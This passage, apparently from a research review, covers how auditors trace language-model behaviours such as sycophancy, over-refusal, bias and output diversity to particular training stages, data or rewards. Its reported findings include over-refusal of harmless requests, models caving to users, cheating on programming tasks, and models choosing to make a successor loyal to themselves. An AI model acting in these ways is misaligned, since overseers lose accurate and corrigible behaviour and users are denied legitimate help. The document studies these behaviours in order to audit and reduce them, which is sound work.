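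Most base models caved too rarely for the same calculation, so the researchers sorted the base model's internal states by whether the tuned model had caved on each question. The questions on which the tuned model caved might be harder, so the researchers subtracted the score that the base model got on the same questions without the cue. That left a signal of 0.01 to 0.09 in the four families other than Qwen, compared with 0.20 to 0.31 above chance in the tuned models.

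Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens the direction three- to fivefold. That ratio is rough because only the base figure is adjusted for question difficulty. It also averages over different kinds of cue. For a direct suggestion from the user, the cue closest to ordinary sycophancy, the base models' signal was 0.17, about half the tuned models' 0.33.

### Testing every checkpoint

Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows only the combined effect of all the post-training stages. Checkpoints saved after each stage let an auditor examine the stages separately, but few developers release them. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) lists OLMo, Instella and variants of Llama 3.1 among the exceptions. OLMo and Tülu 3 are especially useful because their developer, Ai2, also publishes their training data.

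Take the invented model that marked identical essays under boys' and girls' names, with a target of 50%. Suppose an auditor tests four checkpoints and gets these results:

| Checkpoint | Boy's copy marked higher | Pairs with usable marks |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 52% | 80 |
| SFT | 63% | 400 |
| DPO | 41% | 400 |
| RL | 44% | 400 |

If the auditor treats the results as independent samples, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two checkpoints with 400 pairs each is about

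$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{400}+\frac{0.5^2}{400}}\approx 0.069$$

or 7 points. The 22-point drop between SFT and DPO is far larger, and it crosses the target, so the bias reversed during the DPO stage. The reversal also survived RL, because 44% is 6 points below the target and the margin for a single checkpoint is 5 points. But the 3-point rise during RL could be chance, so the auditor can't say that RL began to repair the damage.

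The auditor also cannot say that SFT created the original bias towards boys. The base model produced only 80 usable pairs, so the margin of error for that comparison is 12 points, and the essays it did mark may not be typical.

The table also doesn't show that DPO as a method reverses biases. The preference pairs may have been lopsided, or the DPO stage may have had this effect only because of the earlier SFT. The auditor would also need evidence that the developer was trying to reduce the bias towards boys to call the result an overcorrection.

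Yahia and colleagues applied this design to social bias in OLMo 2, including 92 checkpoints of the 1B version. The model's preference for stereotyped sentences rose fastest in the first 6.82% of pretraining, as it learned basic language skills. The overall score then stayed fairly level through the rest of pretraining, mid-training (a late phase on selected text), SFT, DPO and RL. From early in pretraining, the model tended to prefer stereotypes whose words often appeared together in its training text.

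Some types of bias did shift after pretraining. Between the base and tuned models, the preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

The evidence from Yahia and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. They tested the models' standard post-training, not a correction aimed at stereotypes, and the counter-stereotypical training described earlier did lower Llama 3 8B's score on a similar test. An unchanged stereotype score also doesn't rule out an overcorrection elsewhere. Stereotype tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, while hiring tests have the model make a decision, and tuned models favoured women and Black candidates in more of those decisions than base models did.

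Gupta and colleagues found that sycophancy in OLMo 2 rose sharply during SFT. Before post-training, the model caved on 5.3% of the questions it knew how to answer, and after SFT it caved on 57.7%. The internal direction for sycophancy was also almost as clear after SFT (0.755) as in the final model (0.759). But in OLMo 3, Blank and colleagues found that the largest increase came at DPO. They tested the model by objecting to its answers, while Gupta and colleagues planted a cue in the question, so the two studies may have measured different behaviours as well as different models.

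The stage responsible can also change with the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked three versions of OLMo 3 7B that share a base model and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
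|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (conversation) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same types of training, but Think's SFT data came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Almost all of Think's loss of variety happened during SFT, whereas about a third of Instruct's happened during DPO. Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't bring the variety back, so the answer format wasn't the cause.

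The SFT stage in the Instruct row started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of its diversity, and Instruct's SFT stage recovered 24 points. An auditor who assumed that every SFT stage starts from a base model would attribute the loss to this stage, which partly reversed it.

The stage with the larger effect can differ even between two sizes of the same model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses another measure of variety on a story-writing task. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT reduced variety by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing variety by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT.

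### Rerunning the training

Researchers who run the training can change one part and keep the rest the same. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this to find out when models acquire opinions. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and tested them during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral.

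They used two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability during a stage:

$$M=v_{\text{end}}-v_{\text{start}}$$

Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the stance comes close to its highest or lowest level.

SFT changed opinions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, made Llama 3 3B more neutral on immigration, with a drift magnitude of 0.38 and a drift time of 0.09. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, barely changed neutrality (0.01) but raised support by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets. Neither dataset was meant mainly to teach opinions, but 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

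Bhatia and colleagues then ran preference training with DPO, PPO (an RL method often used in RLHF) and SimPO (a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference model). They report that standard preference data changed opinions little or not at all. That understates some of their results, because support for climate action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. But most shifts were smaller, probably because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions.

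To test that explanation, they created pairs whose two answers took opposite sides. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. So SFT sets a model's values when preference training uses common datasets, but some preference training methods can also change opinions if the paired answers differ enough.

A change that appears after tuning can also depend on what the base model learned earlier. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". One test measured belief bias, the tendency to let prior beliefs affect judgements of logic. On a scale from −1 to 1, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after tuning, while an early OLMo model's score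 fell from 0.04 to −0.32. Comparing the base and tuned models would suggest that the two tuning datasets taught opposite habits.

The researchers then swapped the datasets, tuning each base model on both and repeating each run with three random seeds. Most models built on T5 still had positive scores and most built on OLMo had negative ones, whichever dataset they were tuned on. Across all 32 biases, models also resembled others with the same base more than others with the same tuning data. Grouping by base model gave only loose clusters, with a separation score of 0.104, where 1 would mean perfectly distinct groups. Grouping by tuning data scored 0.028.

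In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining instead. They built four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was pretrained on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were pretrained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. All four then received the same SFT and DPO.

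In the test, each model chose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model pretrained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. After post-training, with a system prompt to behave well, the figures were 34% and 9%. An auditor with only the ordinary model's checkpoints could see that post-training improved its behaviour, but not how much of the remaining problem came from pretraining.

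The model pretrained with bad examples began worst, at 51%, but after post-training it did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that including more bad behaviour in pretraining may make it easier for post-training to target. An auditor who tested only the finished models would be misled about the effects of each kind of pretraining.

Moving the good examples had less effect than removing them. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of base training chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for one trained on them throughout. The study had one run per condition and no RL. Its post-training safety data focused on misuse rather than the behaviours tested, which may have helped the early differences persist.

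A developer can also stop training early. In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models performed similarly to the finished products on several measures, including how often they refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones and cheated on programming tasks.

RL and the other later stages were therefore not needed to produce most of these behaviours. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, and it can't show that RL had no effect, since RL might have produced similar behaviour without SFT. Google DeepMind also warns that the result may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

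### Comparing the models' internals

All these tests measure behaviour that the auditor has thought to look for. Model diffing compares the internal states of two models on the same text, so it can also reveal changes that nobody expected. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends this method to models with different architectures.

A common tool is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It breaks the internal states of both models into a shared list of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Leaving out constant terms, the states h for a text x are

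$$h_{\text{base}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad h_{\text{chat}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Here f_j(x) is how active feature j is, and the two vectors d_j represent that feature in the base and chat models. If a feature's base vector is close to zero and its chat vector isn't, post-training may have created the feature.

That sign can mislead. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were also present in the base model. The crosscoder's training penalises large vectors, which can shrink a weak base vector to zero. A version that instead keeps only the most active features largely avoided this error.

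The researchers also tested whether the features affected what the model wrote. They added features from the chat model to the base model's internal state, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the real chat model's. Near the start of an answer, the half of the candidate features most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%.

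One of these features activates when a user states something false. Others relate to refusals, including one that activates on stereotypes but not on a request for bomb-making instructions. Features like these could help explain overcorrections. For example, an auditor could check whether a false-information feature activates when Tülu 3 denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

About 40% of the features found only in the chat model were active mainly on the chat template's markers. The plain-text comparisons described above put base and tuned models on equal terms by leaving out the template, but they may therefore miss behaviour that the template triggers.

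Minder and colleagues compared models only from before and after post-training, so they couldn't say which stage created a feature. *Represented but misread* used intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5. During SFT, both models changed how they judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Combining the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another traced this change to weights in the early layers. Swapping internal states between checkpoints then showed that, from the middle layers onwards, the change was in how the model processed the question that followed the text, not in how it represented the text.

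Yahia and colleagues used a similar swap to study stereotypes. They scrambled the word that named a group, which disrupted the model's usual preference, and then restored part of its internal state. States from the base model worked about as well in the tuned model as its own did, and vice versa. This supports their finding that the stereotypes came from pretraining.

An intervention can also show how much of a behaviour a feature leaves unexplained. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted the caving direction from tuned models' internal states, the models corrected 7% to 20% of the answers on which they had caved. When random directions were subtracted instead, the models corrected less than 5%. The caving direction influences the answers, but removing it left most of the caving in place.

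Training on a single subject seems easier to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the subject can be identified from simple differences between a model's internal states before and after training. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (*Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026) isolated features behind planted behaviours, such as belief in false facts, in ten test models. Ordinary post-training mixes many subjects, so a small correction within it may be much harder to find.

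### What outsiders can't test

Google DeepMind could stop Gemini's training after SFT because it had the pretrained weights and the SFT data. Outsiders have neither for a closed model and can't see its internal states, so they can only compare its releases.

A developer could help without releasing weights by running the same tests on every checkpoint and publishing the scores with their margins of error. It would also need to say which checkpoint each stage started from and what data it used. Even then, there may be no single checkpoint "after DPO", because developers often repeat and interleave their methods, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* points out.

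Knowing which stage produced a behaviour may not be enough to fix it. Google DeepMind traced many of Gemini's safety-related behaviours to SFT and pretraining, but its *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that the obvious remedy, removing SFT examples that showed an unwanted trait, often worked surprisingly poorly.

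## How can a behaviour be traced to particular training data or rewards?

An auditor who knows that a fault arose during SFT still has to find the examples that caused it, and Tülu 3's SFT data alone contain about 940,000. Murray and colleagues built two tools for this. SURF searches for prompts that trigger a fault. TURF starts from one faulty answer and looks for training examples that could have taught it. Both produce leads, and confirming a lead requires changing the data and retraining the model.

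### Searching for a fault

To use SURF, an auditor writes a rubric that describes the fault, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right. SURF also needs a list of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues took theirs from the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Draw up to five attributes and have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. Do this about 360 times.
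2. Send the prompts to the model under test.
3. Have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. Save the highest-scoring prompts found so far, and make their attributes more likely to come up in the next round.

The weight of an attribute a is

$$w(a)=\sum_j s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a\in A_j]$$

where s_j is the score of saved prompt j, A_j is the set of attributes behind it, and the last term is 1 if a is in that set and 0 if not. Suppose three saved prompts score 90, 80 and 40. The first two ask for a yes or no, and the third mentions physics. The weights are then 170 and 40, so if these were the only attributes, the next draw would pick the yes-or-no attribute 81% of the time.

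SURF needs only a model's answers, so it works on closed models. For each search, the table gives the percentage of the 75 returned prompts that produced the fault.

| Model | Unwarranted rebuttals | Unwarranted refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13 | 100 |
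| Tülu 3 | 85 | 97 |

These figures measure how well the search succeeded and give almost no indication of how often ordinary users encounter the fault. With 360 prompts a round, up to 20 rounds and 15 searches in parallel, SURF can try about 108,000 prompts for one fault in one model. A model could fail on fewer than one in a thousand of those prompts and still fail on all 75 that SURF returns.

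Low figures may be misleading too. Opus 4.5 helped score the answers, so it may have scored its own too leniently. A search built on attributes from Tülu 3's data could miss whatever triggers refusals in a different model.

The faults recur even when the prompts are reworded. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt in 20 ways, and sampled 100 answers to every version. For most faults, the average failure rate was still in the tens of percent.

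### From a faulty answer to the training data

TURF needs the training data, so Murray and colleagues could use it only on Tülu 3. To prepare, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every answer. TURF then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters by meaning, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" land together. Given a faulty answer, it works backwards:

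1. One judge model describes the answer in ten ways without seeing the rubric. A second judge, which does see it, picks the descriptions most responsible for the fault. (A single judge with the rubric tended to offer only useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".)
2. For each description picked, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
3. It looks up the prompts that went with those answers and counts how often each prompt cluster appears.
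4. The suspected trigger is whichever feature of the faulty prompt belongs to the cluster with the highest count.

For example, SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. A search of the training data for answers with extensive code examples showed that 831 of the 1,000 closest matches had prompts in the cluster for highly formal and elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The model seems to have learned to associate ornate English with programming tasks.

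The check on "elucidate" matters because TURF doesn't compare its count with how common a feature is overall. If 80% of training prompts were formal, 831 matches would mean very little. A low count can also be misleading. Tülu 3 sometimes generates the claim that Ai2 made other companies' models, and TURF found only 212 matches for questions about a model's creator, but that is nearly all of the 220 prompts in the data about the model's identity.

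Murray and colleagues didn't retrain Tülu 3 without the ornate coding prompts, so that trace is still unconfirmed. They did test a more trivial habit, in which Tülu 3 tends to end answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in the answers to 93% of the training prompts with that layout, in more than 100,000 examples. When the researchers deleted it from the training answers, the retrained model never used it. When they mixed answers with and without the phrase, the model used it at intermediate rates. Like the ablations on false inventions, these results link the habit to the training data.

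TURF searches only the SFT data, although the faulty answers come from the final model, which has also been through DPO and RL. This usually works because the SFT habits that Murray and colleagues tracked across checkpoints grew or shrank during those later stages but didn't disappear.

In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 65% of the answers use a Python tool for algebra, and 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas that is rare in the other maths data. Tülu 3 can't run the tool, so it sometimes makes up the output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary maths problems made it use the tool 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. The habit persisted even after RL that rewarded correct answers to maths problems, which should have discouraged it.

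### Estimating each example's influence

TURF depends on whether a language model happens to describe the right feature. Data attribution methods avoid this by using the model's weights or internal states. They try to determine how the model's behaviour would change if a particular training example had been missing. Retraining without the example would show this directly, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this is usually infeasible. Testing every example in Tülu 3's SFT data this way would take 940,000 training runs.

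An influence function estimates the answer from one trained model. Let f measure the behaviour, for instance the average log-probability of a set of refusals, and let L(z) be the loss on training example z. The influence of z is

$$I(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on z fastest, so training on z pushes the weights the opposite way. The gradient ∇f is the direction that strengthens the behaviour fastest. The Hessian H measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. The sharper the curve, the less z can shift the weights in that direction, because the shift would raise the loss on the other examples more. A positive score predicts that counting z slightly more in training would strengthen the behaviour.

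The formula assumes that the change to the training data is slight. For example, an invented model might have a single weight, equal to the average of ten numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. The formula predicts that removing the 14 would lower the weight by 0.9. The true drop is 1, because the other nine numbers average 4. The estimate is close because the change is small and the loss is a simple curve. Neither condition holds when an auditor deletes a tenth of a language model's training data.

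The Hessian is also enormous. For a model with 7 billion weights it would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers replace it with an approximation such as EK-FAC, which handles the layers separately. TracIn, a simpler method that *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes, leaves the Hessian out. It compares gradients at several saved checkpoints τ and weights each comparison by the learning rate η:

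$$\text{TracIn}(z)=\sum_{\tau}\eta_\tau\,\nabla L_\tau(z)\cdot\nabla L_\tau(\text{test answers})$$

An example scores highly if a training step on it would also have made the test answers more likely.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that influence scores also often favour examples that share words with the test prompt. An auditor asking why Tülu 3 denies that Franklin invented the lightning rod might get back texts about Franklin, even if the cause is a set of training examples containing denials about other people.

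One method describes the behaviour as a direction in the model's internal state, often called a probe, and measures how training examples influence that direction. The fastest version doesn't use gradients and ranks training examples by how far the model's internal state for each one points along the probe. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, and found harmful data about as well in many of the tests.

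### What happens when the flagged examples go?

The useful studies test a ranking of training examples by removing the top-ranked ones and retraining, because a ranking can look convincing and still be wrong. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) did this for a real fault in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had refused after SFT. The researchers built a probe from the difference between the two checkpoints' answers and used it to rank the 378,000 preference pairs.

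Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut harmful answers by 63%. Many of these pairs had a harmful answer marked as the preferred one. Swapping the labels instead cut harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in maths ability. The data came from 20 models, and dropping every answer written by the four worst cut harmful answers by 84%. Ranking the data cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with a gradient method and $500 with a language model as judge. Removing the flagged pairs didn't make the model refuse more harmless requests.

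The same method failed when Blank and colleagues tried it on sycophancy in OLMo 3, and failure may be more common than success. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) gave a version of OLMo 3 7B a short round of SFT on 25,000 examples. They studied seven habits, including using bold text, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these habits, removing the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked highest worked no better than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained statements that the user's feelings are valid, but removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say this less often.

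Rosser and Lee's methods could find the cause of a behaviour when that cause was concentrated in one set of examples. As a check, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The bad advice made the model give harmful answers on other subjects too. Rosser and Lee then used each method to pick 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Share of the bad advice removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
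|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Removing half of the data at random also reduced the harm (see the random row), so a drop after filtering proves little without that comparison. Filtering with the influence function reduced the harm only slightly more than random removal did.

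Refusal was the only ordinary habit that Rosser and Lee could remove by filtering the training data. A model trained only on coding examples also didn't learn to refuse, but it did once they added the examples flagged for refusal. Adding the behaviour this way is better evidence than removing it, because filtering can appear to work when the training has gone wrong. For instance, one filtered model stopped mentioning ethical theories, but it also scored like a model without SFT on every other habit.

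### When removing data changes nothing

Training data can cause a behaviour even when removing some of that data leaves the behaviour unchanged. Suppose 10,000 examples all encourage the same habit and any 1,000 of them are enough to teach it. Deleting one example, or 5,000, has no effect, although the examples are the whole cause. Google DeepMind gives this as a reason why attribution methods, which normally estimate the effect of removing a little data, miss causes spread across many examples. Rosser and Lee lean towards another explanation for OLMo 3, that the model had already picked up most of these habits before SFT, which merely brought them out.

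Replacing answers is a stronger intervention than deleting them along with their prompts. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of OLMo's prompts with answers written by a newer Gemini model, and Gemini 3 Flash picked up the newer model's habit of doubting that the year was 2026. In 734 of the prompts, one of the available answers mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect on the habit, but keeping them with the answers from OLMo's own training data removed it.

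In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions on four open models to select training examples that seemed to affect whether a model declines unanswerable questions. The selected examples made up 2.5% of the SFT data. Deleting them or doubling their weight had erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers changed the behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

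When Luo and colleagues tried the method on safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B, it produced an overcorrection. They took the examples that seemed to help refusal most and rewrote them as refusals. The model's score on one set of harmful prompts rose from 0.79 to 0.88, but its score on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. Rewriting random examples instead gave an XSTest score of 0.50. However, the score on a different set of harmless prompts rose when they rewrote the selected examples.

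Rewriting training examples tests something different from deleting them. It shows that new answers to the same prompts can change the model, but not that the old answers caused the original behaviour. Google DeepMind's swap comes closer to showing that, because its replacements were ordinary answers rather than examples written to teach the opposite habit.

### Auditing a reward

Sometimes the source of a habit is the score and not the examples. An auditor with access to a reward model can test this without training anything. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) takes an answer y to a question x and has a language model rewrite it to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, while changing as little else as possible. The reward model r scores both versions:

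$$\Delta=r(x,y_{\text{more}})-r(x,y)$$

A positive Δ isn't a fault in itself, because people may like the feature too. The study therefore also asks people to choose between the versions, using 100 examples for each feature. In the standard model of preferences, a gap of Δ between two scores predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer with probability

$$\sigma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

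If extra jargon raises a response's reward score by one point, the reward model predicts that people will choose the version with more jargon 73% of the time. If they choose it only half the time, the reward model scores jargon too highly.

Length and layout are obvious features to check. Reward models often score long answers highly whether or not the answers are helpful, so *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks. To find features that nobody thought to test, *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's choice between two answers. It keeps an explanation as a suspected bias only if the reward model disagreed with people about that pair and the explanation passes a counterfactual test in both directions.

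OpenAI's comparison of answers with and without goblins was a looser version of this audit, because the answers also differed in other ways. To apply the same design to overcorrection, an auditor could take conversations in which a user corrects the model with good evidence, write one reply that accepts the correction and one that holds firm, and see which scores higher. A reward that favours holding firm could teach a model to be stubborn.

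A biased reward might not produce the behaviour, because the model's answers may vary too little for RL to act on, or other rewards may outweigh the biased one. The way to test whether the reward caused the behaviour is to retrain the model with the reward corrected and everything else the same.

### Where the trail runs out

A behaviour is harder to trace to RL than to SFT or DPO because RL has no fixed set of example answers, and each update changes what the model writes next. An auditor who leaves out some answers and reruns the training will get different answers from that point on. If the developer didn't save the original answers, no one can search them.

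In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether attribution works under GRPO by using a bonus reward to train a small Qwen model to answer one nonsense word with another. In an earlier, closely matched set of runs, retraining without the rewarded answers had cut this habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out random answers had changed nothing. The rewarded answers were therefore a real cause of the habit, and a good attribution method should have identified them.

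The standard methods mostly detected which training steps had changed the model, not which answers had taught it the nonsense word. They located the rewarded answers more than four times as well as chance, but so did ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, with no reference to the habit. Results for individual answers were also unstable. One method scored 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, then 0.53 when Nautiyal sampled new answers from the same checkpoint. New answers were needed because the training logs held only hashes, short codes that can identify a text but not reproduce it. The most promising method used the gradients of the nonsense word alone, which gave results in the right direction in all three training runs.

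Outsiders can run SURF on closed models, but they can't use the methods that need training data, gradients or reward scores. Developers can use all of these methods on their own models, but they may still lack some of the relevant data. For example, if they train on answers from another company's model, they may not have the data that gave that model its habits.

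## Can a bias be removed without reversing it or worsening others?

Researchers have brought stereotype scores in small models close to neutral without reversing the bias. Avoiding side effects is harder, because a correction can also change the model's other biases, its general ability and its knowledge of real differences between groups.

### What happens to the other biases?

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried four ways of reducing bias in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each run targeted one kind of stereotype (gender, race, religion or profession), and the researchers then measured all four kinds.

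Two of the methods use a direction in the model's internal state that separates pairs such as "He is" and "She is". They subtract the part of the state h that lies along this direction v, a vector of length one:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Logit steering acts on the model's second-to-last layer, and activation patching acts on the last five. A third method adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. A fourth, BiasEdit, trains small networks that edit the model's weights.

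The main measure combines two StereoSet scores. S is how often the model prefers a stereotypical sentence to its opposite, and L is how often it prefers a sensible sentence to an unrelated one. The combined score is

$$C=L\times\frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}$$

and a perfect model gets 100. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 runs. The scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of measurements. On average, targeting race lowered the score for race by 1.70 points and the score for profession by 3.20.

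These figures don't show how often another bias grew, because C also falls when a model becomes less coherent. Suppose a model has an S of 60 and an L of 90, so that C is 72. If a correction lowers S to exactly 50 but also lowers L to 70, C falls to 70, which counts as harm even though the bias is gone. If the correction instead lowers S to 40 and leaves L unchanged, C stays at 72 even though the bias has reversed. Language ability fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more.

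BiasEdit did best on the stereotype score alone, lowering the targeted score in 72.5% of its runs, compared with 35% for logit steering. But Chand and colleagues counted any fall as a success, even one that took the score far past 50. The results for religion are less reliable than the rest because they come from 78 examples, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points.

Reducing one bias can also reduce others. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) describes a method that targeted only gender and race but also improved scores for religion, nationality and other subjects. It lowered the overall stereotype score of BERT, an older language model, from 60.48 to 51.86, where 50 is neutral. The score of the much smaller TinyBERT fell from 58.16 to 46.22, which is past neutral but closer to it than before.

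Reducing bias can damage a model's general ability in ways that a bias score doesn't show. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested Task Vector, a method that trains a copy of a model to give biased answers and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. On ambiguous questions from BBQ, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of answers counted as free of bias from 52% to 83%, but it also cut the model's accuracy on a test of cause and effect from 94% to 60%. DPO barely reduced that accuracy, but raised the share of unbiased answers only to 59%. Telling the model to reason step by step and avoid bias raised the share to 83% without changing the weights.

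### Bias that direct questions miss

A correction can also remove a bias from the answers to direct questions while strengthening it elsewhere. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta aligned through post-training. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons. Implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

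Alignment cut agreement with explicitly biased statements from 49.6% to 8.1%, but the share of implicit pairings that put "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would reject nearly all the explicit statements and pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

The aligned model seems to have read the two words as colours. When the prompt said they were colours, the share was almost the same, at 93.6%. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the share fell to 38.5%, a moderate bias in the other direction.

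Sun and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3 8B to copy the model's internal state for "black" or "white" into a question that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. States from the aligned model pushed the answer towards colour, while those from the base model favoured neither answer much. States for names pushed the aligned model's answer strongly towards race. The aligned model could therefore still represent race, but it didn't do so when the words were ambiguous. Sun and colleagues suggest that ambiguous words therefore never triggered the habits learned in safety training.

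If that is right, making the model more aware of race should reduce the bias. The researchers tested this in two ways:

- They replaced the internal states for the two words with states taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Changing the early layers worked best, and changes after layer 18 did little.
- They trained the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of the words as references to race. Biased pairings fell to 42.4%, and agreement with the explicit statements fell too.

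After training that changed every layer, the model failed to give a clear answer to 16.8% of questions, up from 0.7% before. Restricting the training to early layers kept this to 3.7%.

These interventions are good evidence that representing race affects the pairings. They are weaker evidence about why the 70B model behaved as it did, because the aligned 8B model still agreed with 61.1% of the explicit statements and so did not show the same contrast. A model that reads "black" as a colour may also be repeating old associations between darkness and evil. Sun and colleagues count such pairings as bias because a reader could reasonably take them as racial. If Meta's training examples taught the model to avoid the subject of race, this is an overcorrection, because the habit spread too far. Otherwise it is a side effect.

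Newer models show a similar gap, though not uniformly. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) signals a person's group through typical characteristics instead of naming it. All eight open models it tested were more biased with these cues than with named groups, while the commercial models stereotyped less than the open ones. Such associations needn't come from alignment. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even simple word co-occurrence models learn human-like biases from ordinary text.

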